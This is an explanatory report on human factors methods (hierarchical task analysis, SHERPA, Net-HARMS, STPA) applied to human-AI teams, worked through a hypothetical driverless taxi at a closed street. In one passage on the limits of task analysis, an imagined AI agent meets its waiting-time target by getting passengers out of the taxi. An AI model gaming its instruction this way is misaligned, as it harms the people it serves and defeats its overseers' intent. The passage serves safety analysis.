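# Human factors methods for AI systems: hierarchical task analysis, STAMP/STPA and EAST

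## Human-AI teams and the methods used to analyse work

Human factors and ergonomics are two names for one discipline, which studies how people interact with the other parts of a system and designs tasks, products and workplaces to suit them. The Federation of European Ergonomics Societies' *What is ergonomics?* gives the official definition, which the Council of the International Ergonomics Association adopted in August 2000. It covers both a science that tries to understand these interactions and a profession that applies that understanding to improve human well-being and the performance of the whole system. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society in the United States has adopted the same text, according to its *Other Definitions of Human Factors and Ergonomics*.

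Human factors specialists have developed structured methods for describing work, predicting errors and finding hazards. Hierarchical task analysis breaks a goal down into sub-goals. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis that treats safety as a control problem. Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST) represents work as linked networks of tasks, agents and information. All three predate current AI systems, and it is unclear how well they apply to work that people share with AI.

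Much of this work concerns sociotechnical systems, in which people, technology and organisations together determine the outcome. On a hospital ward, for example, whether a patient gets the right dose depends on the nurse, the infusion pump, the pharmacy's labels and the staffing rota, and a change to any of them can affect the others.

### Hazards without a failed part

A system of this kind can do harm even when every part of it works to specification. *STAMP/STPA Beginner Introduction*, a set of lecture slides by Thomas from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a probe that NASA lost in 1999. When the legs unfolded during the descent, their touchdown sensors, which were working correctly, sent a momentary signal. The software responded as its requirements specified, by shutting down the descent engines, and the probe fell to the surface,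 hitting it at about 50 miles an hour. This account is a reconstruction, since the probe sent no data on its way down.

Two older methods focus on component failures. In failure mode and effects analysis, the analyst lists a system's parts, the ways each could fail, and the effects of each failure. In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts with an unwanted event and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Both methods suit failures such as a seized pump or a stuck valve. An analyst working on the lander might have thought to list a false touchdown signal as a failure, but neither method by itself prompts this when the sensor and the software both meet their specifications.

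Nancy Leveson, also of MIT, developed STPA with such cases in mind. In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson assumes that accidents can come from unsafe interactions among components as well as from failures. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, writes that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and argues that their assumptions about what causes accidents are no longer complete. Thomas, in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, grants that the traditional techniques have worked well against component failures but says they overlook flawed requirements, software errors and bad interactions. Leveson and Thomas advocate the newer method, so their judgment of competing methods needs independent tests. Their distinction between component failures and unsafe interactions is still sound, because a perfectly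 reliable component can be part of an unsafe system.

### Automation, autonomy and AI

Terms for the machine side of human-AI teams overlap, and writers use them loosely. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), written for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, gives working definitions. Automation is technology that performs a task without continuous input from an operator, and includes mechanical devices and programs that follow fixed rules. An autonomous system can also respond to situations that its designers neither programmed nor anticipated. AI here means highly capable automation for perceptual and cognitive tasks such as recognising objects or planning. It is often part of a larger product, so people using an AI-enabled system may never see the AI as a separate thing.

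Autonomy and AI are therefore different properties. The committee suggests two questions about any agent, human or machine: autonomy from whom, and autonomy to do what? A soldier who may act only on a direct order has little autonomy for that action, while a spacecraft that puts itself into "safe mode" when it detects a fault has a great deal. The spacecraft example fits badly with the committee's definition, because engineers program responses like safe mode in advance. The two questions are more useful than the definition for analysing work, because they tie autonomy to a particular task and to whoever would otherwise decide.

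Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as humans. The textbook chapter *Human-Centred Artificial Intelligence* contrasts it with "narrow" AI, which developers train for specific tasks. Human factors researchers have mostly had to study imagined AGI systems, which limits how far anyone can check their results.

### What makes a team

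A human-AI team is at least one person and one AI system whose tasks depend on each other and serve a shared goal. The AI system must also have some autonomy in carrying out its share of the work. The National Academies committee adopts an earlier definition of such a team, based on the need for "collaboration and coordination to achieve successful task completion". A person using a tool does not form a team with it, because the dependence runs only one way. An infantry soldier relies heavily on a gun, a helmet and a map, but, as the committee points out, none of these has capabilities that depend on the soldier's. Several people who report to the same officer but receive separate orders are not a team either, because their tasks don't depend on each other. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, describe a field that is only beginning to move from studying human-automation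 interaction to studying human-AI teams.

Some researchers reject the word "team". The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued in 2021 that talk of AI teammates may mislead and disappoint users. He preferred terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make clear that the machine serves the person's goals. The committee conceded that the AI systems of its day fell well short of a good teammate, but it kept the metaphor because it cared about what each member has to do, know and contribute, whatever kind of thing the member is. For example, rescuers worked with trained dogs and drones after a condominium collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, and a dog does not have to search as a person would to be useful. Team membership does not imply equal authority either, and the committee reports general agreement that a human should be in charge.

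Whether a human and an AI system are called a "team" makes little difference to how their work is analysed. The analysis has to cover both the operator and the software if each one's next step depends on the other.

When an automated system gives wrong advice, the people who oversee it become more likely to make the same error, according to experiments from the 1990s cited by the National Academies committee. A person who checks an AI system is therefore not an independent safeguard, and an analyst who multiplies the person's error rate by the system's will underestimate the chance that both will err. Communication patterns can spread too. McNeese and colleagues found in 2018 that an AI teammate communicated less proactively than human teammates did, and that over time the people in the team also became less proactive and coordination suffered.

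In the committee's judgement, a human-AI team will outperform people or AI systems working alone only if the people in it can understand and predict the AI system, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions from its output, and control it in time. Each of these is a relation between a person and a machine, so a list of the team's parts would not include any of them.

### The proposal to use these methods on AI

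Human-systems integration means using knowledge about people at every stage of a system's design and operation. The National Academies committee observed that its methods "have had limited application to the design of human-AI teams". The committee said this was largely because AI was being developed in research settings and in industries such as cars and consumer apps, where these methods are uncommon.

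The committee illustrated the consequences with a deep-learning system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Under controlled conditions the system was about as accurate as human specialists, but it proved unusable in clinics in Thailand because of social and physical factors that emerged only in the field. The technology itself creates a second difficulty. Most of the literature on writing requirements for military systems assumes software that performs the same way on every use, but a machine-learning system may perform poorly on data only slightly different from its training data. People then acquire new tasks, such as watching for this.

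The committee's finding is four years old and is a judgement rather than a count of studies. Human-systems integration also covers staffing and training. Since the finding, *Using role-play and Hierarchical Task Analysis for designing human-robot interaction* (2025) has applied hierarchical task analysis to the design of robots that work with people, and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) has applied STPA to the most capable AI models. *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (2024) used an extension of EAST to examine an imagined AGI that runs a road network.

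Slightly before the committee's report, Salmon, Carden and Hancock (2021) suggested in *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems* that the whole human factors toolkit might apply to advanced AI. They used the example of "Prometheus", a hypothetical AGI described by the physicist Max Tegmark, and considered what fifteen categories of human factors method could do for the design of such a system. They concluded that all fifteen could contribute, though some methods would need extending. Because the review rejects none of the categories, it gives designers little help in choosing between them. The researchers also had no way to check whether the methods would find the real hazards of a hypothetical machine. The paper does provide an agenda and a case for starting before any such system exists.

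*A framework of human factors methods* (Salmon, King and colleagues, 2024) matches human factors methods to the phases of the defence life cycle, from identifying a needed capability through design to operation. It is intended to help make AI in defence safe, ethical and usable. The researchers built the framework by reviewing the available methods and holding a series of workshops. They urge developers to apply human factors methods early, but acknowledge that researchers still have to develop methods for weighing ethical principles at the very start of the cycle, before a design exists.

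*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) also argues for examining how people and autonomous systems interact early in design, because AI can add capabilities while making a system difficult to reason about. It presents its approach as an addition to established human factors and safety engineering. A new system has no accident records, so early analysis has to work without them. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes STPA as promising for autonomous ships because analysts can use it without a large body of historical safety data.

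### A driverless taxi at a closed street

All three methods can be applied to the same hypothetical case. A driverless taxi carrying a passenger turns into a street that firefighters have closed. A fire engine blocks one lane, the other is open, and a fire officer is waving at the car. The vehicle software cannot find a route that it rates as safe, so it stops the taxi and sends a request for help to a remote operator.

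Five agents take part:

- The **vehicle software** controls steering, speed and brakes throughout, and sends camera images to the company's control centre.
- The **remote operator** looks after several taxis at once. She cannot steer the car from her desk, but she can approve a route that the software proposes, draw a different one, or order the car to stay where it is.
- The **passenger** can talk to the operator over an intercom and can ask to get out.
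- The **fire officer** has authority over the street but no direct link to the taxi company. He has his voice and his hands.
- The **fleet dispatcher** assigns journeys and can keep other taxis away from the street, provided that someone tells him about the fire.

The operator and the software make up a human-AI team. The software can't move the car until she answers, and she knows the street mainly through the images it sends. The software has a good deal of autonomy in steering but very little in deciding whether to pass a fire engine. Deciding which agent, human or machine, does each task is called function allocation. Here, it is not obvious whether the operator or the software should interpret the officer's wave, which could mean "come through" or "go back".

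The scene can end badly even if no component fails. Suppose the images reach the operator a few seconds late. She sees an open lane and approves a route along it, but during the delay the firefighters have pulled a hose across the road. The software has no category for a flat hose, so it follows the approved route. The taxi stops on the hose, and the crew inside the building loses water. The cameras, data link and brakes have all worked to specification, and the operator has made a reasonable decision given the images she had.

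An analyst using hierarchical task analysis asks what has to be done, and in what order, to get the taxi safely out of the street. An analyst using STPA asks which commands could lead to harm, and in what circumstances. An analyst using EAST asks how tasks and information connect the five agents, and what information each agent has at each moment.

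## Hierarchical task analysis and the prediction of errors

John Annett and Keith Duncan, psychologists at the University of Hull, set out hierarchical task analysis (HTA) in 1967. At the time, employers who wanted to train workers relied on time-and-motion study, in which an observer records each movement and how long it takes. This suited repetitive factory work but revealed little about the job of a chemical plant operator, who may barely move for an hour and then have to work out why a temperature is rising. Annett and Duncan instead described such a job by what the operator has to achieve.

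Hierarchical task analysis (HTA) draws on a theory in which a person compares the present state with a goal and keeps acting until the two match. A plant operator who wants a tank at 80 degrees reads the gauge, adjusts a valve and reads the gauge again. In HTA, a unit of this kind is an operation, which consists of a goal, the information that shows how far away the goal is, and the action that closes the gap.

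In *Hierarchical task analysis*, Stanton (2006) reviewed more than 30 years of the method's continuous use and found only three governing principles. First, the goal defines the task, and the analyst should be able to measure success in real terms such as output or quality. Second, a goal breaks down into sub-goals, and the analyst judges each by what it contributes to the goal above. Third, the sub-goals are parts of the goal, and this relationship does not specify the order in which people carry them out.

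Plans set the order of the sub-goals. A plan may put them in sequence, offer a choice between them, repeat them until some condition holds, or run several at once. Doing the right tasks in the wrong order can cause a failure. For example, a remote operator who approves a route before checking whether her pictures are up to date may send the taxi over a fire hose, even though she has done both tasks.

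### A task tree for the taxi

The *Hierarchical Task Analysis flowchart* by Stanton, Salmon and Rafferty (2013) presents the procedure as a loop. The analyst states the overall goal, lists the operations beneath it and writes a plan for them. She checks whether the list is adequate and revises it if it isn't. She then decides whether to break down each operation further, until she has considered them all. She collects her data through interviews, observation, questionnaires and walkthroughs.

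For the driverless taxi stuck in a street that firefighters have closed, a tree with two levels below the overall goal might look like this:

- 0 Get the taxi and its passenger safely out of the street. *Plan 0: do 1, then 2, then 3. If 3 ends in an approved route, do 4. If it ends in an order to wait, repeat 2 and 3 until there is an approved route. Do 5 alongside 2, 3 and 4.*
  - 1 Stop and call for help. *Plan 1: do 1.1, then 1.2, then 1.3.*
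    - 1.1 Recognise that no available route is safe
    - 1.2 Bring the taxi to a halt
    - 1.3 Send a request for help, with camera images
  - 2 Find out what is happening in the street. *Plan 2: do 2.1, then 2.2 and 2.3 in either order.*
    - 2.1 Check that the images are current
    - 2.2 Locate vehicles, people and obstacles
    - 2.3 Interpret the fire officer's signals
  - 3 Decide what the taxi should do. *Plan 3: do 3.1, then either 3.2 or 3.3.*
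    - 3.1 Work out possible routes
    - 3.2 Approve a route
    - 3.3 Order the taxi to wait
  - 4 Leave the street. *Plan 4: do 4.1 and 4.2 together. If there is a new obstacle, stop and go back to 2.*
    - 4.1 Follow the approved route
    - 4.2 Watch for changes in the street
  - 5 Keep people informed. *Plan 5: do 5.1 and 5.2 in either order, and again whenever the situation changes.*
    - 5.1 Tell the passenger what is happening
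    - 5.2 Tell the dispatcher what state the street is in

A tree contains only the tasks its analyst thought of. *Human-Autonomy Teams* (Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of people who supervise driverless passenger fleets from a control room. Many of their tasks are in the tree above, such as identifying objects for the vehicle and giving it points to steer through. The paper also lists communication with emergency crews, which the tree omits because nobody at this taxi company can speak to the fire officer. A designer who compared the two lists might notice the omission and decide to fit a loudspeaker.

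Even a tree of this size takes some effort to read, because the reader has to remember the plans while looking at the tasks. In *New graphical and text-based notations for representing task decomposition hierarchies*, Huddlestone and Stanton examined the usual notations using cognitive load theory, which concerns the limits of working memory. They found several features that can make an HTA hard to read and construct, and proposed a revised notation.

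### When to stop

Any of the thirteen bottom-level tasks could be split again, and so could the resulting subtasks. Under Annett and Duncan's stopping rule, the analyst estimates the probability of failing at a task, P, and the cost of that failure, C, and stops splitting the task when P × C is acceptably small.

Suppose the taxi company will accept an expected loss of £5 per call for help on any one task (all figures here are invented). Operators forget to speak to the passenger (5.1) on one call in 20, and each lapse costs £40 in refunds. The expected loss is £2, so the analyst does not break that task down further. Operators fail to notice that their images are old (2.1) on only one call in 5,000, but the resulting accident costs £100,000 on average. The expected loss is £20, so the analyst splits the task into reading the time on the image, comparing it with the clock, and asking for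 a new image if the gap is more than two seconds. At this level of detail she can see a remedy, which is to have the software calculate and display the gap.

The SafeTeam Consortium's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), a guide from a European aviation project, acknowledges that analysts can rarely know P and C. A new AI system may have no failure record at all, and C could include someone's death if a fire crew loses water. Multiplying P by C also gives a frequent nuisance the same weight as a rare disaster when the products are equal. Many analysts use a looser test and stop when more detail would add nothing to the purpose of the study. Accident investigators, for example, can stop once they have a satisfactory explanation and a remedy to propose.

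People who use HTA disagree about how much it achieves. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality says in *Hierarchical Task Analysis* that the method gives significant insight into a task and provides input to several other methods, but that it is primarily descriptive, typically of little direct use for finding design solutions, and laborious for large tasks. The SafeTeam Consortium, following Annett, holds that HTA is analysis and "not merely task description". The difference probably lies in how people use it. An analyst who applies the stopping rule seriously has to estimate where failure is likely, which identifies the task's weak points, while drawing the tree without that estimate produces only a description.

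### Who does each task

The tree shows the tasks that have to be done, but not which agent does each one. The table shows two ways of dividing the thirteen tasks among the agents. The first is the taxi company's present arrangement, and the second is a redesign in which the fire officer has a control panel on the outside of the car.

| Task | Present arrangement | Possible redesign |
|---|---|---|
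| 1.1 Recognise that no route is safe | Software | Software |
| 1.2 Bring the taxi to a halt | Software | Software |
| 1.3 Send a request for help | Software | Software |
| 2.1 Check that the images are current | Operator | Software |
| 2.2 Locate vehicles, people and obstacles | Operator and software | Fire officer and software |
| 2.3 Interpret the officer's signals | Operator | No longer needed if he uses the panel |
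| 3.1 Work out possible routes | Software or operator | Software |
| 3.2 Approve a route | Operator | Fire officer |
| 3.3 Order the taxi to wait | Operator | Fire officer |
| 4.1 Follow the approved route | Software | Software |
| 4.2 Watch for changes in the street | Software | Software and fire officer |
| 5.1 Tell the passenger what is happening | Operator | Software, by recorded message |
| 5.2 Tell the dispatcher about the street | Operator | Software |

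The redesign removes one task and leaves the rest of the tree unchanged, but the risks are very different. The fire officer, unlike the operator, can see the hose, but he has never been trained to move a taxi and has a fire to fight. An analyst with only the tree would have no reason to prefer either arrangement.

According to the SafeTeam Consortium, Stanton counts this neutrality as a strength because the same tree can cover people, equipment and whole teams. But it complicates the stopping rule, because the probability of failure (P) depends on which agent does the task. An analyst who moves a task from one agent to another has to estimate P again and may have to reopen a branch she had closed.

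HTA gives no guidance on how to divide tasks between people and machines. For decades, designers have used a list of eleven statements about what people or machines do better, which the psychologist Paul Fitts drew up in 1951. The SafeTeam Consortium calls the list a good starting point but reports three objections to methods based on it. First, these methods treat the abilities of people and machines as fixed, although a task may suit one agent now and another in ten minutes. Second, they treat a task as something a machine can take over without changing the rest of the work. Third, they divide up duties without accounting for how the agents will cooperate.

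### SHERPA: errors one task at a time

Error prediction starts at the bottom level of the tree. In the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA), which David Embrey published in 1986 for the process industries, the analyst assigns each bottom-level task to one of five classes, each with a fixed list of possible errors.

| Class of task | Errors to consider |
|---|---|
| Action, such as pressing or steering | Too long or too short; mistimed; in the wrong direction; too little or too much; misaligned; right action on wrong object; wrong action on right object; wrong action on wrong object; omitted; incomplete |
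| Checking | Omitted; incomplete; right check on wrong object; wrong check on right object; wrong check on wrong object; mistimed |
| Retrieving information | Not obtained; wrong information obtained; incomplete |
| Communicating | Not communicated; wrong information communicated; incomplete |
| Selecting between options | Omitted; wrong selection |

The analyst keeps the errors that seem credible. For each one, she records the consequence and looks for a later task where someone could catch the error. She rates the error's probability as low, medium or high, marks whether the consequence is critical, and suggests a remedy in equipment, training, procedures or organisation.

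Task 2.1, checking that the images are current, belongs to the checking class. The operator may omit the check because two other taxis are waiting for her. She may check only one of several cameras, which makes the check incomplete. With several taxis on her screen, she may read the time on another car's images, which is the right check on the wrong object. She may assume an image is recent because it is sharp, which is the wrong check on the right object. Or she may check too early. If she then spends fifteen seconds puzzling over the officer's wave, images that were current when she checked them will be old by the time she approves a route. The sixth error type, a wrong check on the wrong object, identifies no further errors here.

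The early check is the most instructive of these errors, because an operator who makes it has followed her procedure. She then approves a route over a hose she has never seen. The only later chance to catch the mistake is task 4.2, watching for changes in the street, but the software has no category for a flat hose, so the analyst records no recovery. The analyst might rate the probability as medium and the consequence as critical. Having the software disable the approval button whenever the images are more than two seconds old would help more than telling operators to be careful.

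Without SHERPA's list, an analyst would probably think of a forgotten check but perhaps not of one made too early. The list covers only the outward form of an error, so the analyst has to identify the cause herself, which requires knowing the work well. She also considers only one task at a time. She notes the consequences of each error, but SHERPA has no procedure for tracing them through the rest of the tree.

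### Net-HARMS: errors that spread

Clare Dallat, Paul Salmon and Natassia Goode published the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System (Net-HARMS) in 2018 to deal with this. They first applied it to instructor-led outdoor activities, where a decision made in an office weeks earlier can put a group in danger on a river. The analyst again begins with an HTA, then redraws the tasks as a network, with a line between two tasks wherever one affects the other.

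The list of faults is shorter than SHERPA's and fits organisations as well as individuals. There are ten:

- Five concern the task itself. People may do it at the wrong time, omit it, do it inadequately, do it with an inadequate object such as a faulty tool, or do an inappropriate task in its place.
- Four concern communication, which may be missing, wrong, inadequate or mistimed.
- One is adverse conditions in the environment.

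The analyst goes through the network twice. On the first pass she applies the list to each task, much as in SHERPA. On the second she takes each credible fault, follows the lines to the neighbouring tasks and applies the list again to see what the fault could do there. The risks found on the second pass are called emergent risks in Net-HARMS because they come from the connection between tasks.

A line joins the image check to task 2.2, locating vehicles, people and obstacles. If the operator omits the check, she does task 2.2 inadequately because her pictures are old, and she misses the hose, a result that SHERPA also produced. Another line leads from task 2.2 to task 5.2, telling the dispatcher what state the street is in. The operator therefore wrongly tells the dispatcher that one lane is clear. The dispatcher, who has been keeping other taxis away, sends the next one down the same street.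 By following the lines, the analyst has traced one missed check to a second vehicle and to a dispatcher who never saw the images.

This thoroughness takes time. The thirteen tasks give up to 130 combinations of task and fault on the first pass. On the second, each line between two tasks gives up to 100 pairs of faults in each direction, so a network with 20 one-way lines would have up to 2,000 pairs. The analyst has to check every pair, though she can dismiss most of them quickly, and someone has to decide which of the many plausible chains are worth spending money on.

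Net-HARMS suits human-AI teams better than SHERPA in one respect. It assigns faults to tasks rather than to people, so the analyst can apply the same list of faults to the software and the operator, and trace a fault from one to the other.

### HTA for digital assistants in aviation

The EU-funded SafeTeam project built a design method around HTA for teams that add an AI-based assistant to a cockpit or an air traffic control room. The method is intended for engineers with little or no training in human factors. The SafeTeam Consortium aims for 80% of the benefit of fuller methods at 20% of the cost, but the project did not measure either figure.

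The method has three phases. In the first, the team draws an HTA of the work as people do it now. It gives each agent a colour to show who does each task, which a plain tree does not show, and labels each bottom-level task as acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision or carrying out an action. In the second phase, the team copies the tree and edits it to show the proposed design. A task that passes from a pilot to the software stays where it is and changes colour. The team then moves the affected tasks into a table and records which tasks depend on which. In the third phase, the team works through a list of questions for each type of task and adds columns to the table for risks and remedies.

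In one of the project's cases, a digital assistant predicts whether an aircraft's approach to the runway will become unstable. The design adds two tasks, collecting approach data and making the prediction. In the table, the prediction affects several of the pilots' existing tasks, including monitoring speed and track and announcing deviations. The risks follow from those links. A false alarm could lead the pilots to break off the landing and climb away, which carries its own risks. A missed warning could leave them thinking that a dangerous approach was safe. The pilot who monitors the instruments might grow complacent, or tire of needless alerts. The table proposes recurrent training and sensible alert limits to address complacency and needless alerts, but its entry for false predictions is "To be decided".

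The complacency entry is the most useful because it concerns a task that the designers had not changed. The pilot still monitors the speed with the same instruments, but now has an assistant that usually detects problems first. A designer who looked only at the new software would have missed this risk. However, an experienced human factors specialist would identify this kind of risk without a table, so the example doesn't show how much the method adds.

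The consortium developed the method alongside two cases, the approach assistant and an assistant for air traffic controllers, and revised it as the teams had problems. This shows that engineers can use the method, but not that it helps them find more hazards, and the 2023 report describes the final version as "still untested". A proper test would need measures of how well people and the assistant work together. The SafeTeam Consortium's *Human-Machine Collaboration in Operations and Performance Monitoring* (2025) is a guide to choosing these measures. It covers trust, workload, attention and communication, among others, and lets teams reuse the HTA from the design stage to describe what they are evaluating.

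### Failures at the point of exchange

A method from December 2025 begins with the exchanges between human and machine. It builds on work by LaMonica and colleagues (2022), who modelled a human-AI team as two linked decision loops. In each loop, an agent observes, orients itself, decides and acts. The loops exchange information as they run, possibly at very different speeds.

According to *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, that model lacked a systematic list of failure types and was not part of a structured process for tracing failures to their effects. The paper, from the company Synoptix, supplies both in a five-step procedure. The analyst draws an activity diagram with a separate lane for each agent and marks every point where an arrow crosses between a human lane and a machine lane. She then applies a general list of failures to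 each crossing, adapts the entries to the system, and traces each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects. The procedure is close to that of Net-HARMS, except that the diagram replaces the HTA.

The list itself has entries that SHERPA lacks. For the machine's output, the analyst considers six properties:

- accuracy, meaning how often the output is acceptable;
- bias, a persistent pattern in the unacceptable outputs;
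- variability, or how much the output differs when the input is the same;
- stability, or how much the output changes when the input changes slightly;
- uncertainty, which covers how the system handles and reports levels of confidence;
- robustness, meaning how gracefully performance declines near the edge of what the designers intended.

For the human side, she considers whether people will use the output as the designers meant, misuse it, abuse it or ignore it.

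The worked example is an imaginary AI system that recommends the order in which aircraft should land. It was inspired by a real incident in December 2023, when an overloaded controller missed a chance to give an earlier landing to an aircraft that had declared a fuel emergency. The analysis concentrates on the moment when the controller looks at a recommendation. The recommended order may keep changing, or the controller may be unable to understand it in time. This second failure may lead the controller to ignore the system or to accept its advice without understanding it. The analysis traces the failure back to unfamiliar data and to a system that overreacts to small changes. The remedies include a warning when the system is close to the limits of the conditions it was designed for, and a check on operators who accept or reject advice in unusual patterns.

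These failure types would help with the taxi. For example, SHERPA has no error type for a proposed route that flips between left and right as smoke drifts across the camera, which could easily confuse the operator. However, no one has shown that the method finds more failures than other methods do. The same people invented both the air traffic system and its failures, so the example shows how to carry out the analysis but provides little evidence of what an analyst would miss.

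In *There's no "I" in HAT*, Rebensky, Nguyen and colleagues adapted a third approach, team task analysis, to military teams of people and AI agents. Team task analysis comes from research on human teams and is used to find out which skills to train or select for. In the adapted version, the analyst describes all the tasks, lists the human's and the agent's separately, and lists what each member must do to help the others. The analyst then identifies which tasks depend on each other, picks out the critical ones, works out the skills and machine characteristics they require, and links those skills and characteristics to the team's goals. Rebensky and colleagues present these seven steps as a starting point and do not report testing them.

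They also explain why such an analysis is hard. Human and agent roles overlap, which is hard to reconcile with their own instruction to draw up separate lists. An agent may change its level of automation mid-task, so the person has to adapt. Software updates can change what an agent does without the person knowing what changed or why. A drone may fly itself well but identify targets badly, so one rating for the whole machine means little.

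### Where the tree strains

HTA depends on evidence about work, but some of the work that human-AI teams will do has never been done, so analysts cannot watch it or interview anyone who has done it. SafeTeam's method is meant mainly for changes to an existing system, and the SafeTeam Consortium warns that the method may need further modifications for a wholly new one. Analysts can borrow from similar jobs, as Correa-Jullian and colleagues do when they draw on control rooms in the nuclear, oil and gas, and maritime industries. These comparisons are limited because, for example, a nuclear operator runs a stationary plant and has no passengers to look after.

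A tree may also leave out the thinking that the work requires. *Cognitive task analysis* (2006) finds traditional methods sufficient for describing physical steps but often inadequate for cognitive processes. "Interpret the fire officer's signals" is a single line in the taxi's tree, but it accounts for most of the difficulty. In *Hierarchical task analysis vs. cognitive work analysis*, Salmon, Jenkins and colleagues (2010) compared HTA with a method that maps the purposes and constraints of a job instead of a particular way of doing it. They found the outputs highly complementary and recommended using both methods on the same system, which is sound advice if the team has the budget for two analyses.

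Changing roles cause a different problem. Rebensky and colleagues distinguish four ways of sharing control. Basic automation is either fully on or fully off. With adaptive automation, the computer moves tasks between itself and the person as demands change, while with adjustable automation, the person moves them. With mixed initiative, the two decide together and the person authorises the result. An HTA with one colour for each task fits basic automation. For adaptive automation, the SafeTeam Consortium advises drawing several versions of the tree.

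The tree is neutral between agents, so when control passes from the software to the operator, the tasks already on it only need new colours. But the handover also creates new tasks. Somebody has to notice that control has passed, find out what the other agent was doing and confirm who is now responsible. A tree for either fixed arrangement leaves these tasks out because they exist only when the roles change. An analyst who wants to catch errors at the handover has to add it as a separate task, with a plan that specifies when it happens.

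The hardest case is an AI system that forms its own sub-goals. The taxi company might hand the whole job of rescuing stranded taxis to an AI agent and tell it to cut the time passengers spend waiting in them. The agent could then start asking passengers to get out and walk, because an empty taxi has nobody waiting in it. "Empty the taxi" would not be on the analyst's tree, so nobody would have applied a list of errors to it. SHERPA has no entry for an unwanted extra task. Net-HARMS has a category for inappropriate tasks, but the analyst still has to imagine which one the agent might choose.

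A defender of HTA can reply that the method is meant to describe goals, not how an agent reaches them. Annett and Duncan could specify that the tank should stay at 80 degrees without knowing how a plant operator thinks. Similarly, the taxi's tree begins with getting the taxi *and its passenger* safely out of the street, so an agent that leaves the passenger beside a fire has failed at that goal, however it made that decision. The analyst can treat the AI system's share of the work as one closed box at the bottom of the tree, define success, and monitor whether the system achieves it.

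The reply is right about what HTA can specify, and it gives designers a reason to write down the goals before they choose the software. It helps much less with prediction, because SHERPA and Net-HARMS both work from the bottom-level tasks, and an analyst who treats the software as a closed box has no tasks inside it to examine. She can still list the ways its output might be late, wrong or missing, and trace the effects of each on the operator and the dispatcher. But she would find the sub-goal of emptying the taxi only if she also looked for ways to satisfy the company's instruction while failing the passenger, and neither method's error list would lead her to do that.

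## STAMP and STPA: treating safety as a control problem

An analyst who cannot list everything an AI agent might do can still list the conditions the taxi must never get into. A safety constraint is a rule that excludes such a condition. For example, "The taxi must stay out of the area where firefighters are working" applies whether a person, a program or both chose the route. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) builds a theory of accidents around such constraints, called the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP).

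STAMP is a theory, so it has no steps to follow. Analysts use STPA, a procedure based on STAMP, to find hazards before they lead to accidents. Accident investigators use a companion procedure, Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST).

### Accidents as inadequate control

Leveson, as quoted in *Accident analysis and systems thinking* (2016), attributes accidents to "inadequate control or enforcement of constraints on safety-related behavior" at each level of the structures that develop and operate a system. In the engineering sense used here, a controller gives commands to a process and receives feedback about their effects. It chooses commands using a control algorithm, which relies on a process model, the controller's representation of the state of the process. This model is a set of stored values in a program and a mental model in a person. Training, procedures and experience shape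 the decisions a person makes from that mental model.

An accident can start anywhere in this loop. In Thomas's (2024) analysis of the Mars Polar Lander loss, the false touchdown signal gave the software a process model in which the probe was already on the ground, so the software shut down the engines, which would have been the right command after landing.

Missing feedback can mislead people in the same way. Leveson gives the example of a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose pedals kept breaking, although identical pedals lasted well in real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop. The simulator did not reproduce this dip, so pilots braked harder and longer than necessary. A change to the software would give pilots the missing feedback, whereas stronger pedals or stricter training would have left the cause of the hard braking in place.

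Most systems have many control loops, arranged in a hierarchy. Air traffic controllers instruct pilots, pilots set the automation, and the automation moves the aircraft. At higher levels, airlines and governments exercise control through procedures and laws. Each level sets constraints for the level below and needs feedback on whether those constraints are being met.

The 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, shows how control can weaken at several levels at once. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warmed it with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst inside. It did react, and gas built up. The liquid in a connected vessel then rose too high, so an automatic system closed the outlet to the flare to keep liquid out of the flare, as its designers had intended. This also trapped the gas. The pressure rose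 faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded.

The protection devices had all worked as designed. Leveson's 2026 paper analyses the accident again and looks for causes further up the hierarchy. The operators had no training in starting up the plant, thought the alarms and pressure swings were normal, and could not see how fast the temperature was rising. Their managers had let them write the start-up instructions themselves, without a review by safety specialists. The catalyst's composition had changed since tests found it harmless, and nobody had repeated the tests. Government inspectors mostly checked that the company had the right documents.

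This analysis explains why the operators added heat to a reactor that was already too hot, which a verdict of "human error" would not. Leveson worked from the official accident report, so she could only guess at the reasons for a decision when the investigators had not asked about them.

Leveson says that STAMP includes every cause of accidents found in older theories and adds others. This breadth makes the theory hard to refute, because after any accident an investigator can name a control that was missing or too weak. The better test is whether analysts who start from STAMP find hazards before an accident that others miss. STAMP's emphasis on control has also attracted AI researchers. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) chose STAMP mainly because it models sociotechnical systems as control structures and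 attributes safety problems to a loss of control within them.

### Losses and hazards

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides STPA into four steps. The analyst defines the losses and hazards, models the control structure, identifies unsafe control actions, and writes loss scenarios that explain how losses could occur. She can revise an earlier step if she finds something new in a later one.

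A loss is anything that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. It may be a death, but also a failed mission or a damaged reputation. For the driverless taxi in the closed street, suppose that the company and the fire service agree on two:

- L-1: Injury to a person
- L-2: Delay to the emergency response

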